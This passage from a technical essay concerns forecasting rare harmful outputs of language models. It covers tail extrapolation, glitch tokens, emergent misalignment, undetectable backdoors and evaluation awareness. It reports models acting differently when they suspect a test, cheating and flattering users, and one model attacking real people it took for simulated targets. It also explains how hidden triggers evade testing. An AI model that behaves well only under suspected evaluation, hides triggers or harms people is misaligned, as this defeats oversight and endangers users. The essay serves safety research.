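The same lines give the chance that the output appears at least once when each prompt gets one answer. That chance is about 43% over 100,000 uses of model A, but only about three in a billion over a billion uses of model B. If the line holds, a thousand near misses can justify as much confidence that the output will never occur as hundreds of billions of ordinary tests in which it doesn't appear.

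The choice of scale strongly affects the forecast. If the tester had assumed that $\ln p$ itself rises in a straight line, the forecast for model A would have reached 1 at 10,000 prompts, instead of 0.01, and then gone above 1, which is impossible for a probability. Jones and colleagues justify the double logarithm partly by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's loss tends to fall in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power grows. The loss on a text is $-\ln p$, and searching more prompts for the worst one is a bit like using more computing power for optimisation. They offer this as intuition, so the main support for the method has to come from how well it forecasts.

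### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics, such as culturing a pathogen. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the information. The researchers measured elicitation probabilities for two Claude models and their two base models. They then split the prompts into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and forecast the elicitation probability of the worst prompt in each deployment set.

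They compared the line with a simpler baseline that fits a normal curve to all the test scores rather than concentrating on the top ten. These are the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a specific harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts that give a telling keyword a probability above a set threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
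| Chance that the specific sentence appears at least once | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, which is large for most purposes but small next to the range of probabilities involved. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal curve.

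In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or more answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. They then forecast how often the worst prompt would produce the keyword in deployments of up to 10,000 prompts. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5, compared with 0.47 for the assumption that the worst prompt in deployment would match the worst one in the test. When some deployment prompt produced the keyword more than half the time but no test prompt had, the forecast correctly predicted that such a prompt would appear in three out of four cases.

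Sampling like this can't measure very small probabilities. With 100 answers per prompt, the lowest measurable probability above zero is 1%, and the line needs ten prompts with non-zero scores. If no prompt elicits the output more than once in a million answers, there will be no near misses to extrapolate from. Parulekar and Liu suggest that methods like theirs could supply better estimates for the forecast. Angell and colleagues tried something similar with importance sampling, and their estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests predicted the worst risks among the other 70% well. But that remainder was little more than twice the size of the test set, so the result is only weak evidence about forecasts for much larger sets of requests.

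Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned actions. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model its job, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each. One question asked whether it would rather shape a government agency's policies from scratch or analyse the existing ones. Others were about avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. In forecasting the highest probability of a misaligned choice, the line had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the normal curve. But the two methods did about equally well when they averaged over random groups of ten questions.

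All of these deployments were at most about a thousand times the size of the test, which was necessary to check the forecasts. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extending the line by a factor of a million. On a log-log plot, that is twice as far as the longest distance Jones and colleagues checked, though they think it "only requires slightly more extrapolation". Their test and deployment prompts also came from the same source, and nobody was adapting the prompts to the model's answers.

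### Errors when the line is too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors in this method come from. An accurate forecast needs two things to be true. The tail must be log-linear, meaning that the logarithm of the survival function stays close to a straight line all the way to deployment scale. The test set must also be representative, in the sense that it contains the kinds of prompt that will score highest in deployment. They showed that the error for the worst deployment prompt is approximately

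$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual} \approx T + C - G,$$

where $T$ comes from random variation in the scores, $C$ from curvature in the tail, and $G$ from kinds of prompt that the test set lacks.

The random term $T$ usually makes the forecast too high. With 44 test prompts, the method assumes that one prompt in 45 would exceed the highest score. The true fraction varies between test sets, and its average on a logarithmic scale is one in 79. The error is smaller for lower scores, so the fitted line rises too quickly. When Schwarzer and Niekum forecast from 44 prompts to 891, the average forecast for a perfectly straight tail was the value expected from 2.7 times as many prompts. The excess grows as the deployment set gets larger relative to the test set. When it is a thousand times larger, the forecast is the value expected from nearly ten times as many prompts. This fits with Jones and colleagues'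 finding that their forecasts were more often too high than too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum advise against relying on a forecast's bias towards caution, because the size of the bias depends on the shape of the tail and the number of scores used. Their corrections remove the average bias but not the random variation. In the 44-to-891 case, the typical error after correction is equivalent to misjudging the number of prompts by a factor of about 14, even if the tail is perfectly straight.

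Curvature can make the forecast too low, if scores rise faster than the line as prompts get rarer, or too high, if they flatten out. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tried, with up to 32 billion parameters, the forecast from 44 prompts was typically too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, it was too low by a factor of between 5 and 246. Larger models weren't consistently easier or harder to forecast.

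These results look much worse than those of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts tended to be too high. This may be partly because Jones and colleagues used larger test sets and generated all the prompts for a given substance from one set of instructions, which probably made the prompts much more alike than those from real users. But more test prompts don't reliably fix the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum separately analyzed the same kind of score for one small model, always forecasting to ten times the size of the test set. The average forecast was well below the truth with 1,000 test prompts, slightly above it with 5,000 and far above it with 25,000, so any one of these results would have misled a tester about which way the method errs.

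### A dangerous group of prompts that the tests missed

The term $G$, which Schwarzer and Niekum call the occupancy term, is the most serious one for anyone who wants to claim that an output will never occur. Suppose model B has the hidden trigger from the Welsh example, a product code that appears in one prompt in 100,000 and always produces the output. A test of 1,000 random prompts will almost certainly miss it. The ten highest scores and the line will then be exactly what they would have been without the fault. The tester will still calculate a three-in-a-billion chance that the output appears in a billion uses, although it will appear about 10,000 times.

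In general, if a dangerous group makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of all prompts, the chance that it is absent from $M$ tests but present among $N$ uses is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^M\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^N\right].$$

This chance is high whenever $\varepsilon$ is well below $1/M$ and well above $1/N$. With a thousand tests and a billion uses, that covers groups with frequencies from about one in a few thousand to one in several hundred million.

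Schwarzer and Niekum point out that using more of the scores, placing them differently or fitting a more flexible tail has no effect on this error when the dangerous group is absent from the tests. If a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, nobody can forecast the rare scores from the common ones. Anthropic's summary of the work by Jones and colleagues compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths to predict the temperature further down. A hot spring on the lake bed would make the prediction wrong without affecting any of the readings.

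Checking that the test prompts resemble real ones overall doesn't help much either. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two populations of prompts can be almost identical by two standard measures of difference and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart, if the deployment is large enough. Their construction adds a group of dangerous prompts that makes up only two in every $N$. This barely changes the population as a whole, but a deployment of $N$ prompts will probably contain at least one of them.

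The straight line is therefore a prior about the output space, a belief that whatever causes the worst failures in deployment also causes weaker versions of them in testing. This is plausible when a model's resistance wears down gradually, as it may when one source sends hundreds of slightly different requests for the same forbidden recipe. It is much less plausible if the output has a separate trigger. A model that misbehaves only when its prompt has a particular hash might give the output a negligible probability on every other prompt, so its near misses would look the same as those of a model without the trigger. The same could be true of a model that misbehaves on purpose and waits for a particular opportunity.

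The ten scores can show that the line bends within the tested range, but they can't rule out a separate group of prompts. A tester who can guess what such groups might be, such as prompts in Welsh or prompts with damaged text, can test each group and fit a separate line to it. The forecast then depends on whether the list of groups is complete.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum's own remedy is to change the model so that the line describes it better. During training, they repeatedly split a large collection of prompts at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. They fit the line to the test set, compare it with the highest deployment scores, and adjust the model to reduce the loss

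$$\sum_{j} w_j\left(\text{forecast}_j - \text{actual}_j\right)^2,$$

where $j$ counts down from the highest deployment score over all the ranks that lie beyond the reach of the test set. The weights $w_j$ make each tenfold increase in deployment size count equally.

A model could also become more predictable by failing more often. In one early run, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method therefore uses only the parts of the adjustment that would lower a prompt's risk score.

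The method was tested on a password game, in which a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, is given a secret password and told never to reveal it. Most prompts were moderately difficult attempts to extract the password. About one in 300 was far more dangerous, because an automated attack had adjusted its wording to work against this particular model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Before training, the forecast of the highest leak probability was typically off by a factor of more than 50. Training reduced this to a factor of about two on passwords that the model had not trained on, and cut the squared error about 60-fold.

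Training the model directly to leak less cut the squared error by less than a factor of six, as did correcting the forecasts afterwards without changing the model. Making a model safer doesn't necessarily make it more predictable, because lowering all the scores together can leave the dangerous prompts as far above the line as before. In this game, though, both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, which makes a leak so unlikely that the accuracy of the forecast hardly matters in practice.

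The other main experiment used a gridworld, a simple simulation in which an agent moves from square to square towards a goal. About 0.15% of layouts contained many traps. The forecast used 96 layouts to predict the agent's worst performance on 1,920 layouts. Training for predictability cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as training the agent simply to perform better. After a further correction to the forecasts, training for predictability cut the error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for training for performance.

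In the first attempts on natural prompts, forecasts for the toxic WildChat prompts improved, but the trained models had collapsed. Most of the replies that Schwarzer and Niekum checked consisted of asterisks, so they don't count those runs as evidence for the method. A gentler version, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour, cut the squared error by a factor of about three, and the models still answered ordinary prompts normally.

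Training against a score can also make the score less meaningful. The password score measures only the chance that an answer begins with the password, so a model could improve its score by leaking the password later in the answer. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer answers from each of several larger models in a harder version of the game. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its answers, 170 of which didn't begin with it. The trained models didn't leak it in any of theirs.

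These experiments worked because the dangerous prompts were in the training collection, even though they were usually missing from the small test sets. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the trained models on new passwords and layouts, but only with the kinds of prompt and layout used in training. A developer who doesn't know about the product code can't deliberately include it in the collection. Unless it gets in by chance, training doesn't directly make the model's behavior more predictable when the code appears.

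## Outputs and behaviours that prior reasoning missed

The product code is hypothetical, but researchers have found real inputs that work much like it. They have also found unexpected behaviours that weren't rare, which testers could have caught with a hundred suitable questions if anyone had thought to ask them.

### Words that training barely touched

In early 2023, most people would probably have expected GPT-3 to be able to repeat any word back to them. Rumbelow and Watkins, who were studying how language models represent tokens, found strings that it couldn't repeat. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it reliably answered "distribute". A version of GPT-3 answered "You're a jerk" to one such request and "You are a banana" to another.

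They then tried all 50,257 tokens in GPT-3's vocabulary and, after further checks with ChatGPT, were left with 374 problem tokens. They classed 241 of these as merely confusing, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". The other 133 or so made the models stall, insult the user or write something bizarre.

Rumbelow and Watkins offered a partial explanation. The developers had built the vocabulary from a broad sample of web text, which seems to have included usernames, game logs and text from the back ends of online shops. They then trained the models on more carefully chosen text, in which some of those strings hardly appeared. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) gives the same cause for glitch tokens, as they are now called, saying that the model sees them too few times in training to form stable representations of them.

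The belief that training had shaped the model's response to every word it could take as input was wrong in this case. The models almost never wrote these strings themselves, as someone could have predicted from the strings' absence from the training data. But that reasoning would not have predicted the insults the models produced when a user typed the strings.

Many of the strings also made GPT-3 give different answers to the same prompt under greedy decoding, which is supposed to give the same answer every time. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several answers had almost equal logits, so tiny rounding errors determined which one it gave.

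Ordinary tests had little chance of finding any of this. If a string appears in one prompt in ten million, a thousand prompts from real users have a 0.01% chance of including it. But a tester who drew a thousand tokens at random from the vocabulary, with every token equally likely, would have had a 93% chance of including at least one of the 133 strangest.

OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT within weeks, but *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) noted that glitch tokens had turned up in various other models. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the whole vocabulary of ten open models and found that on average 14.88% of tokens were faulty. They counted a token as faulty if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters, which is a much broader definition than Rumbelow and Watkins used. For between 15% and 29% of the faulty tokens, depending on the model, counting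 was the only task the model failed.

In a more worrying safety test, the researchers inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them. When the researchers encoded the same text with better-trained tokens, the figure fell to 6.1%. The two versions of each request look identical to a human reader.

Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but the forum post they cite for Claude, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, describes a different problem. Its author sent Claude "see the below" with nothing below it and got very strange responses. The author suspects that the model was continuing what looked like an unfinished prompt. Every word in that prompt is common, so checking the entire vocabulary token by token would not have revealed this behaviour.

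### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small, specialised set of examples. This can change how the model behaves on subjects the examples don't touch, so its earlier record on those subjects may no longer hold. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code gave harmful or hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

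Later studies have produced it with several other kinds of training data:

| Subject of the narrow training | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|
| Misaligned code | 4.01% |
| Scatological preferences | 4.52% |
| Aesthetic preferences | 5.88% |
| Medicine | 26.8% |
| Sports | 27.3% |
| Finance | 34.5% |

The first three rates come from *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in research on misalignment and takes its figure for code from another study. For the two kinds of preferences, its researchers collected 150 answers to each of eight questions used by Betley and colleagues, and an automated judge scored the answers for coherence and alignment. The rates leave out incoherent answers. The last three rates come from *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), which used eight answers to each of 168 questions outside the training subject.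 The models, questions and scoring differed, so the table doesn't show that finance is a more dangerous subject than code.

None of these outputs is rare. Even if one appears in only 4% of answers to suitable questions, the chance of not seeing it in a hundred such answers is less than 2%. Testers could miss these outputs because their prior beliefs made the suitable questions seem not worth asking. A developer who had trained a model on code and tested only its code could have run a million tests without learning that its answers on other subjects had changed.

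The prior reasoning failed because it relied on the earlier model's record and on the assumption that training affects only behaviour close to its subject. Training against one insult usually affects other insults too. Emergent misalignment also spreads beyond the training examples, but in an unwanted direction.

Avoiding harmful training data may not be enough to prevent misalignment. *Position* describes the two sets of preferences as benign and concludes that misalignment can arise without any malicious content. The results for the two sets are based on 54 and 47 answers that a single automated judge marked as misaligned, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

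Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow training caused broad misalignment, which varied between questions. A model's internal activations on a question before the training could help predict how well aligned its answers to that question would be afterwards. Developers could use this to choose which known questions to check first, but not to find questions that nobody has written.

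### Triggers that no feasible test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trigger deliberately planted in a model can go undetected despite extensive testing or close inspection of the model's weights. The paper's two main results differ greatly in scope.

A malicious trainer can plant a hidden trigger in any machine-learning model that learns from labelled examples, and nobody can detect the trigger by sending the model inputs and looking at its outputs. A stronger result covers only certain learning algorithms that work with randomly generated features. With these algorithms, a trigger can stay hidden even from an inspector who has the architecture, the weights and the training data. This second result doesn't extend to the way developers train large language models today.

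Both results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any feasible computer to solve. Someone with unlimited computing power could still find the triggers.

In terms of Bayes' rule, "undetectable" means that every feasible test has almost the same chance of a clean result whether or not the trigger is there. If a harmless model passes with probability $a$, and the two chances differ by at most $\delta$, then

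$$\frac{\Pr(\text{clean} \mid \text{trigger})}{\Pr(\text{clean} \mid \text{no trigger})} \ge 1 - \frac{\delta}{a}.$$

The cryptographic assumptions make $\delta$ negligible, so the ratio is practically 1 for any test that a harmless model would normally pass. An inspector who starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the supplier planted a trigger will still think so after every feasible test has come back clean. Only other evidence, such as who trained the model and who could have tampered with the process, can lower that estimate.

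The theorem shows that a malicious trainer could plant such triggers, but not how often anyone does, and it gives no reason to think that honest training creates them by accident. As with the secret phrase behind a hash, the general public might never see the output even though the person who planted the trigger can produce it.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Clean tests are evidence about real use only if the two are alike in the right way. Statisticians call the required condition exchangeability. Let $X_i$ be 1 if the output appears in run $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, where some runs are tests and others are real uses. The runs are exchangeable for a particular person if reordering them never changes the probability that this person assigns to a series of results:

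$$\Pr(X_1 = x_1, \dots, X_m = x_m) = \Pr(X_{\sigma(1)} = x_1, \dots, X_{\sigma(m)} = x_m)$$

for every reordering $\sigma$. Swapping a test with a real use must therefore make no difference. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who views an endless series of runs this way must reason as if they all shared one unknown rate, with a prior over its possible values. Laplace's rule relies on such a shared rate. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, there are two rates, and clean tests may say little about the one that matters.

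A model's answers depend only on its input and on chance, so it can't distinguish a test from real use if the two inputs are identical. It can tell them apart only if the input contains a clue, such as a suspiciously convenient password in a file or an implausibly dramatic scenario. Testers can avoid such clues by replaying real conversations, but this is harder when they want to know what a model would do in a crisis that hasn't happened yet.

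The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and neither considering it nor believing it necessarily changes what the model does.

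Suppose a model never produces the output when it suspects a test, and produces it at rate $r$ when it doesn't. Let $g_T$ be the share of tests in which it is suspicious, and $g_U$ the share of real uses. The rate in tests is then $(1-g_T)\,r$, which the rule of three limits to $3/n$ after $n$ clean tests. For the rate $p$ in real use, this gives

$$p = (1-g_U)\,r \le \frac{1-g_U}{1-g_T} \times \frac{3}{n}.$$

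If the model were suspicious in 96% of tests and never in real use, ten thousand clean tests would give an upper bound of 0.75%, 25 times the usual 0.03%, because only 400 of them would be informative. If it were equally suspicious in real use, the usual bound would still hold. To decide how much to discount the tests, a tester therefore also needs to know how often the model is suspicious in ordinary use and how much the suspicion affects its behaviour.

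Evidence is mixed on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a large effect in one model, from an experiment that peralice describes as tentative. The experiment used a task that invited cheating, with or without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7% in Anthropic's Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Testing Fable 5.2 only with the line would have underestimated its cheating rate without the line by a factor of about five.

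Testers need evaluation invariance, which cheema (2026) defines in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* as the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being evaluated. A model could recognise every test and still be perfectly invariant. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits and found signs in 43% of the transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how far this awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

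A model's written output doesn't always show whether it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open models it examined distinguished internally between evaluation and deployment. One possible remedy is to change that internal activity directly. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it would with real users.

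Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated as part of the evaluation. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think its environment isn't real. Good behaviour under the same suspicion deserves less weight, because the model may be behaving well only for the test.

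Some evaluators and developers already allow for the possibility that a model can tell when it is being tested. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in its models, based partly on experience with earlier models and on its alignment assessment. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. If it is, both arguments are weaker, because much of what a company knows about its earlier models also comes from tests.

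### A hunch that the formal evaluations missed

A general impression of a model is sometimes a better guide to its behaviour than measurements are. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

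OpenAI's testing gave it good reason for confidence. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations it used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. The update also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together might have made the model more sycophantic.

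Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive results and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. The release finished on a Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and the company began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

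The mistake was to believe that the evaluations covered every kind of behaviour that mattered. The testers caught only part of the problem, since they worried about tone and style but none of them explicitly named sycophancy in the company's hands-on testing. Their worry was also based on answers they had seen. A feeling that a model will never mock a grieving customer is about answers nobody has seen, so the GPT-4o case gives less reason to trust it.

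A hunch like this is stronger evidence of a problem if testers rarely have it about harmless updates. Suppose one update in ten has a serious problem, and testers find 80% of those updates slightly off. If they also find 30% of harmless updates slightly off, their unease raises the probability of a problem from 10% to 23%, but if that rate is only 5%, the probability rises to 64%. OpenAI's account doesn't include these rates. The company has since said that it will block releases based on such impressions even when the measurements look good, which will sometimes mean holding back a harmless update.

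### Why these cases give no error rate

People publish failures of intuition because they are surprising. They rarely publish a correct expectation that a model would not do something, such as switch languages in the middle of an invoice. The published failures therefore don't show that confidence in "never" is usually misplaced.

Suppose engineers hold 10,000 beliefs of the form "this model will never do that", and that five false ones become famous while nobody publicises the true ones. The public record would look the same whether ten of the beliefs were false or a thousand, although the error rate would be 0.1% in the first case and 10% in the second.

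Selection can also hide failures, so the published cases give only a minimum count. People who had ruled out an output may never learn that it appeared once in a private conversation, and a well-hidden trigger may never be found.

Even a complete record would need a rule for which beliefs to count. Anyone could push the error rate close to zero by including a separate belief for each 40-digit number that a model won't guess. The rate is meaningful only for a stated kind of belief, such as beliefs that fine-tuning won't affect unrelated subjects. Rumbelow and Watkins checked a complete list of 50,257 tokens and found 374 problem tokens, a rate of 0.7%. But they chose that question because they had already seen models fail at it, so the rate is little evidence about other things that people take for granted.

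A later review of Rumbelow and Watkins's post notes that glitch tokens no longer seem surprising now that researchers understand the mechanism, and warns that this looks like hindsight bias. People may decide that they would have foreseen the problem, and so trust their judgement about the next one too much.

To measure fairly how often people are wrong when they call an output impossible, they would have to list such outputs before anyone looks for them, and someone would have to check the whole list afterwards. Rushby and colleagues proposed a similar check on aircraft certifiers' forecasts.

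## How much confidence in "never" survives the chance of error

Nobody has kept a fair record of how often people are wrong when they call an output impossible. An assessor can still allow for error in a particular case by estimating how likely the reasoning behind an output's tiny probability is to be wrong, and how often the output would occur if that reasoning were wrong.

### Sound and flawed arguments

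Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked this out for catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and accidents at particle colliders. If a safety report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, that is really the probability given that the report's argument is sound. More generally, let $s$ be the probability that an argument is sound. If the event has probability $p_1$ when the argument is sound and $p_2$ when it is flawed, its overall probability is

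$$s\,p_1 + (1-s)\,p_2.$$

Suppose an engineer derives a rate of $10^{-18}$ for some output by multiplying three probabilities of one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the derivation is flawed, perhaps because the three conditions share a cause that nobody noticed, and in that case the output appears once in 10,000 uses. The probability that it appears in the next use is

$$0.99 \times 10^{-18} + 0.01 \times 10^{-4} \approx 10^{-6}.$$

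Nearly all of this total comes from the second term. Halving the chance of a flaw would roughly halve the total, but the total would barely change if the derivation had given $10^{-30}$ or exactly zero.

Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw is more likely to have made an extremely low estimate too low than too high, because practically any other value is higher.

The $10^{-6}$ isn't a rate, however, and putting it into the formula for repeated uses gives the wrong answer. The flaw is either there in every use or in none:

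| Uses | Chance of at least one occurrence at a steady rate of one in a million | Chance in the engineer's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.6% |
| A million | 63% | 1% |
| A billion | Practically 100% | 1% |

The engineer can therefore be 99% confident that the output will not occur in a billion uses, much like someone who assigns a probability of 0.99 to its rate being exactly zero. There is a 1% chance that it will appear about 100,000 times in those uses.

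Ordinary tests could never confirm a rate of $10^{-18}$, but they can reveal flaws that produce the output much more often. If a flaw produced the output once in 10,000 uses, 100,000 tests would have only a 0.005% chance of missing it. Not seeing the output in those tests would cut the probability of such a flaw from 1% to about one in two million. But a flaw that produced the output once in 100 million uses would almost certainly go undetected in the same tests, and would still cause about ten occurrences in a billion uses.

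### How often careful arguments fail

The 1% in this example is invented. Real figures are hard to get, so Ord and colleagues looked for rough substitutes. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 0.006% of their papers, but one statistical analysis estimated that the figure would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Based on such evidence, Ord and colleagues consider one error per thousand simple calculations a reasonable guess.

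The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. A 1999 analysis put the chance that the collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory would create a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimate.

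The argument turned out to have a gap. It relied partly on the observation that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but anyone who can observe this must live on a planet that survived. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected analysis put the risk even lower, below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so the formula needs a separate estimate of how likely the event is if the argument fails.

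Smaller probabilities make the problem worse. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist mentioned probabilities below $10^{-40}$ when speaking about a possible black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, and objects that the chance of an error in such a number is much larger than the number itself. The post *probability a number is prime* (2010) raises a similar doubt about a calculation that leaves less than one chance in $10^{50}$ that a number isn't prime, since a bug in the program is surely more likely than that.

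Ord and colleagues divide the possible failures into errors of theory, model and calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of one kind of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. Estimates of rare outputs can fail similarly. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their method's severe underestimates to a fitted distribution whose tails didn't match those of the model's activations. A 1% chance of a serious flaw looks too low for an estimate that depends on an unchecked tail.

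The same reasoning applies to *Probing the Improbable* itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that its argument is wrong and a report's figure of $10^{-9}$ should be accepted as it stands, and a 10% chance that the argument is right and the figure should be raised to $10^{-6}$. The weighted average is still about $10^{-7}$.

### How well people judge extreme probabilities

A person is well calibrated if the statements they call 99% likely turn out true 99% of the time. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Infinite Certainty*, uses this to show how strong a claim a high probability is. Someone who is 99.99% sure of a statement should be able to make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. At 99.9999%, they should be wrong about once in a million statements, which would take about a year to say at one every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could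 reach 99.99% even for "53 is a prime number".

*Infinite Certainty* (de Blanc, 2008) illustrates the difficulty with an anecdote. Someone agreed to pay $100 if 7 turned out not to be prime, then accepted the same bet on 11, 13 and other numbers. They correctly refused 27, 33, 39 and 49, but accepted 51, which is 3 × 17.

This shows that people get careless when they make a long series of confident statements. It doesn't show that the bettor should have doubted that 7 was prime. Anyone can check 53 by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and 7, and can repeat the check later or look the number up. It is more useful to ask how often conclusions checked this thoroughly turn out to be wrong. An engineer who carefully examines one supposedly impossible output may be right to be very confident about it, while one who quickly dismisses 500 of them has probably made at least one mistake like taking 51 for a prime.

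Studies find that people are fairly well calibrated at moderate probabilities. In a three-year forecasting tournament on world politics, thousands of people gave probabilities for hundreds of events. Their confidence roughly matched their accuracy, with about 3% overconfidence overall and more in their most confident forecasts. Weather forecasters and experienced bridge players, who quickly learn whether they were right, also tend to be well calibrated.

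Forecasters' track records can't show whether anyone can recognise a one-in-a-billion event. If forecasters called 300 events practically impossible and none happened, their error rate could still be as high as 1%, by the rule of three. Checking a claimed error rate of one in a million this way would take about three million resolved forecasts.

*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reports the opposite bias, in which forecasters tend to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1 and so overestimate low ones. One reason is that a guess about a 1% event can be too high by many percentage points but too low by at most one.

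The two findings are compatible because people can overestimate the rates of rare events on average and still badly underestimate some of the events they rate least likely. The second finding applies when a colleague puts an output's rate at $10^{-9}$, because the listener knows the estimate but not the true rate. Unless the colleague has very good grounds, the expected rate is higher than the stated one.

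Statistical models can be overconfident too. Just before the 2016 US presidential election, the Princeton Election Consortium's *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* gave Hillary Clinton a 98–99% chance of winning. A more conservative assumption lowered this to about 95%, and FiveThirtyEight had been giving her 60–70%. Clinton lost. One result can't prove that 98% was wrong, but changing one assumption had made the estimated chance of a loss 2.5 to 5 times as high. Polls provide far more direct evidence about an election than clean tests do about an output with a rate of $10^{-9}$.

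### Why each string can't have its own floor

A simple response to all this would be never to give anything a probability below some floor, such as one in a million. For individual strings, this is impossible. There are about $3.6 \times 10^{39}$ possible 20-character passwords. If each had at least a one-in-a-million chance of being the model's next answer, the probabilities would add up to at least

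$$3.6 \times 10^{39} \times 10^{-6} = 3.6 \times 10^{33},$$

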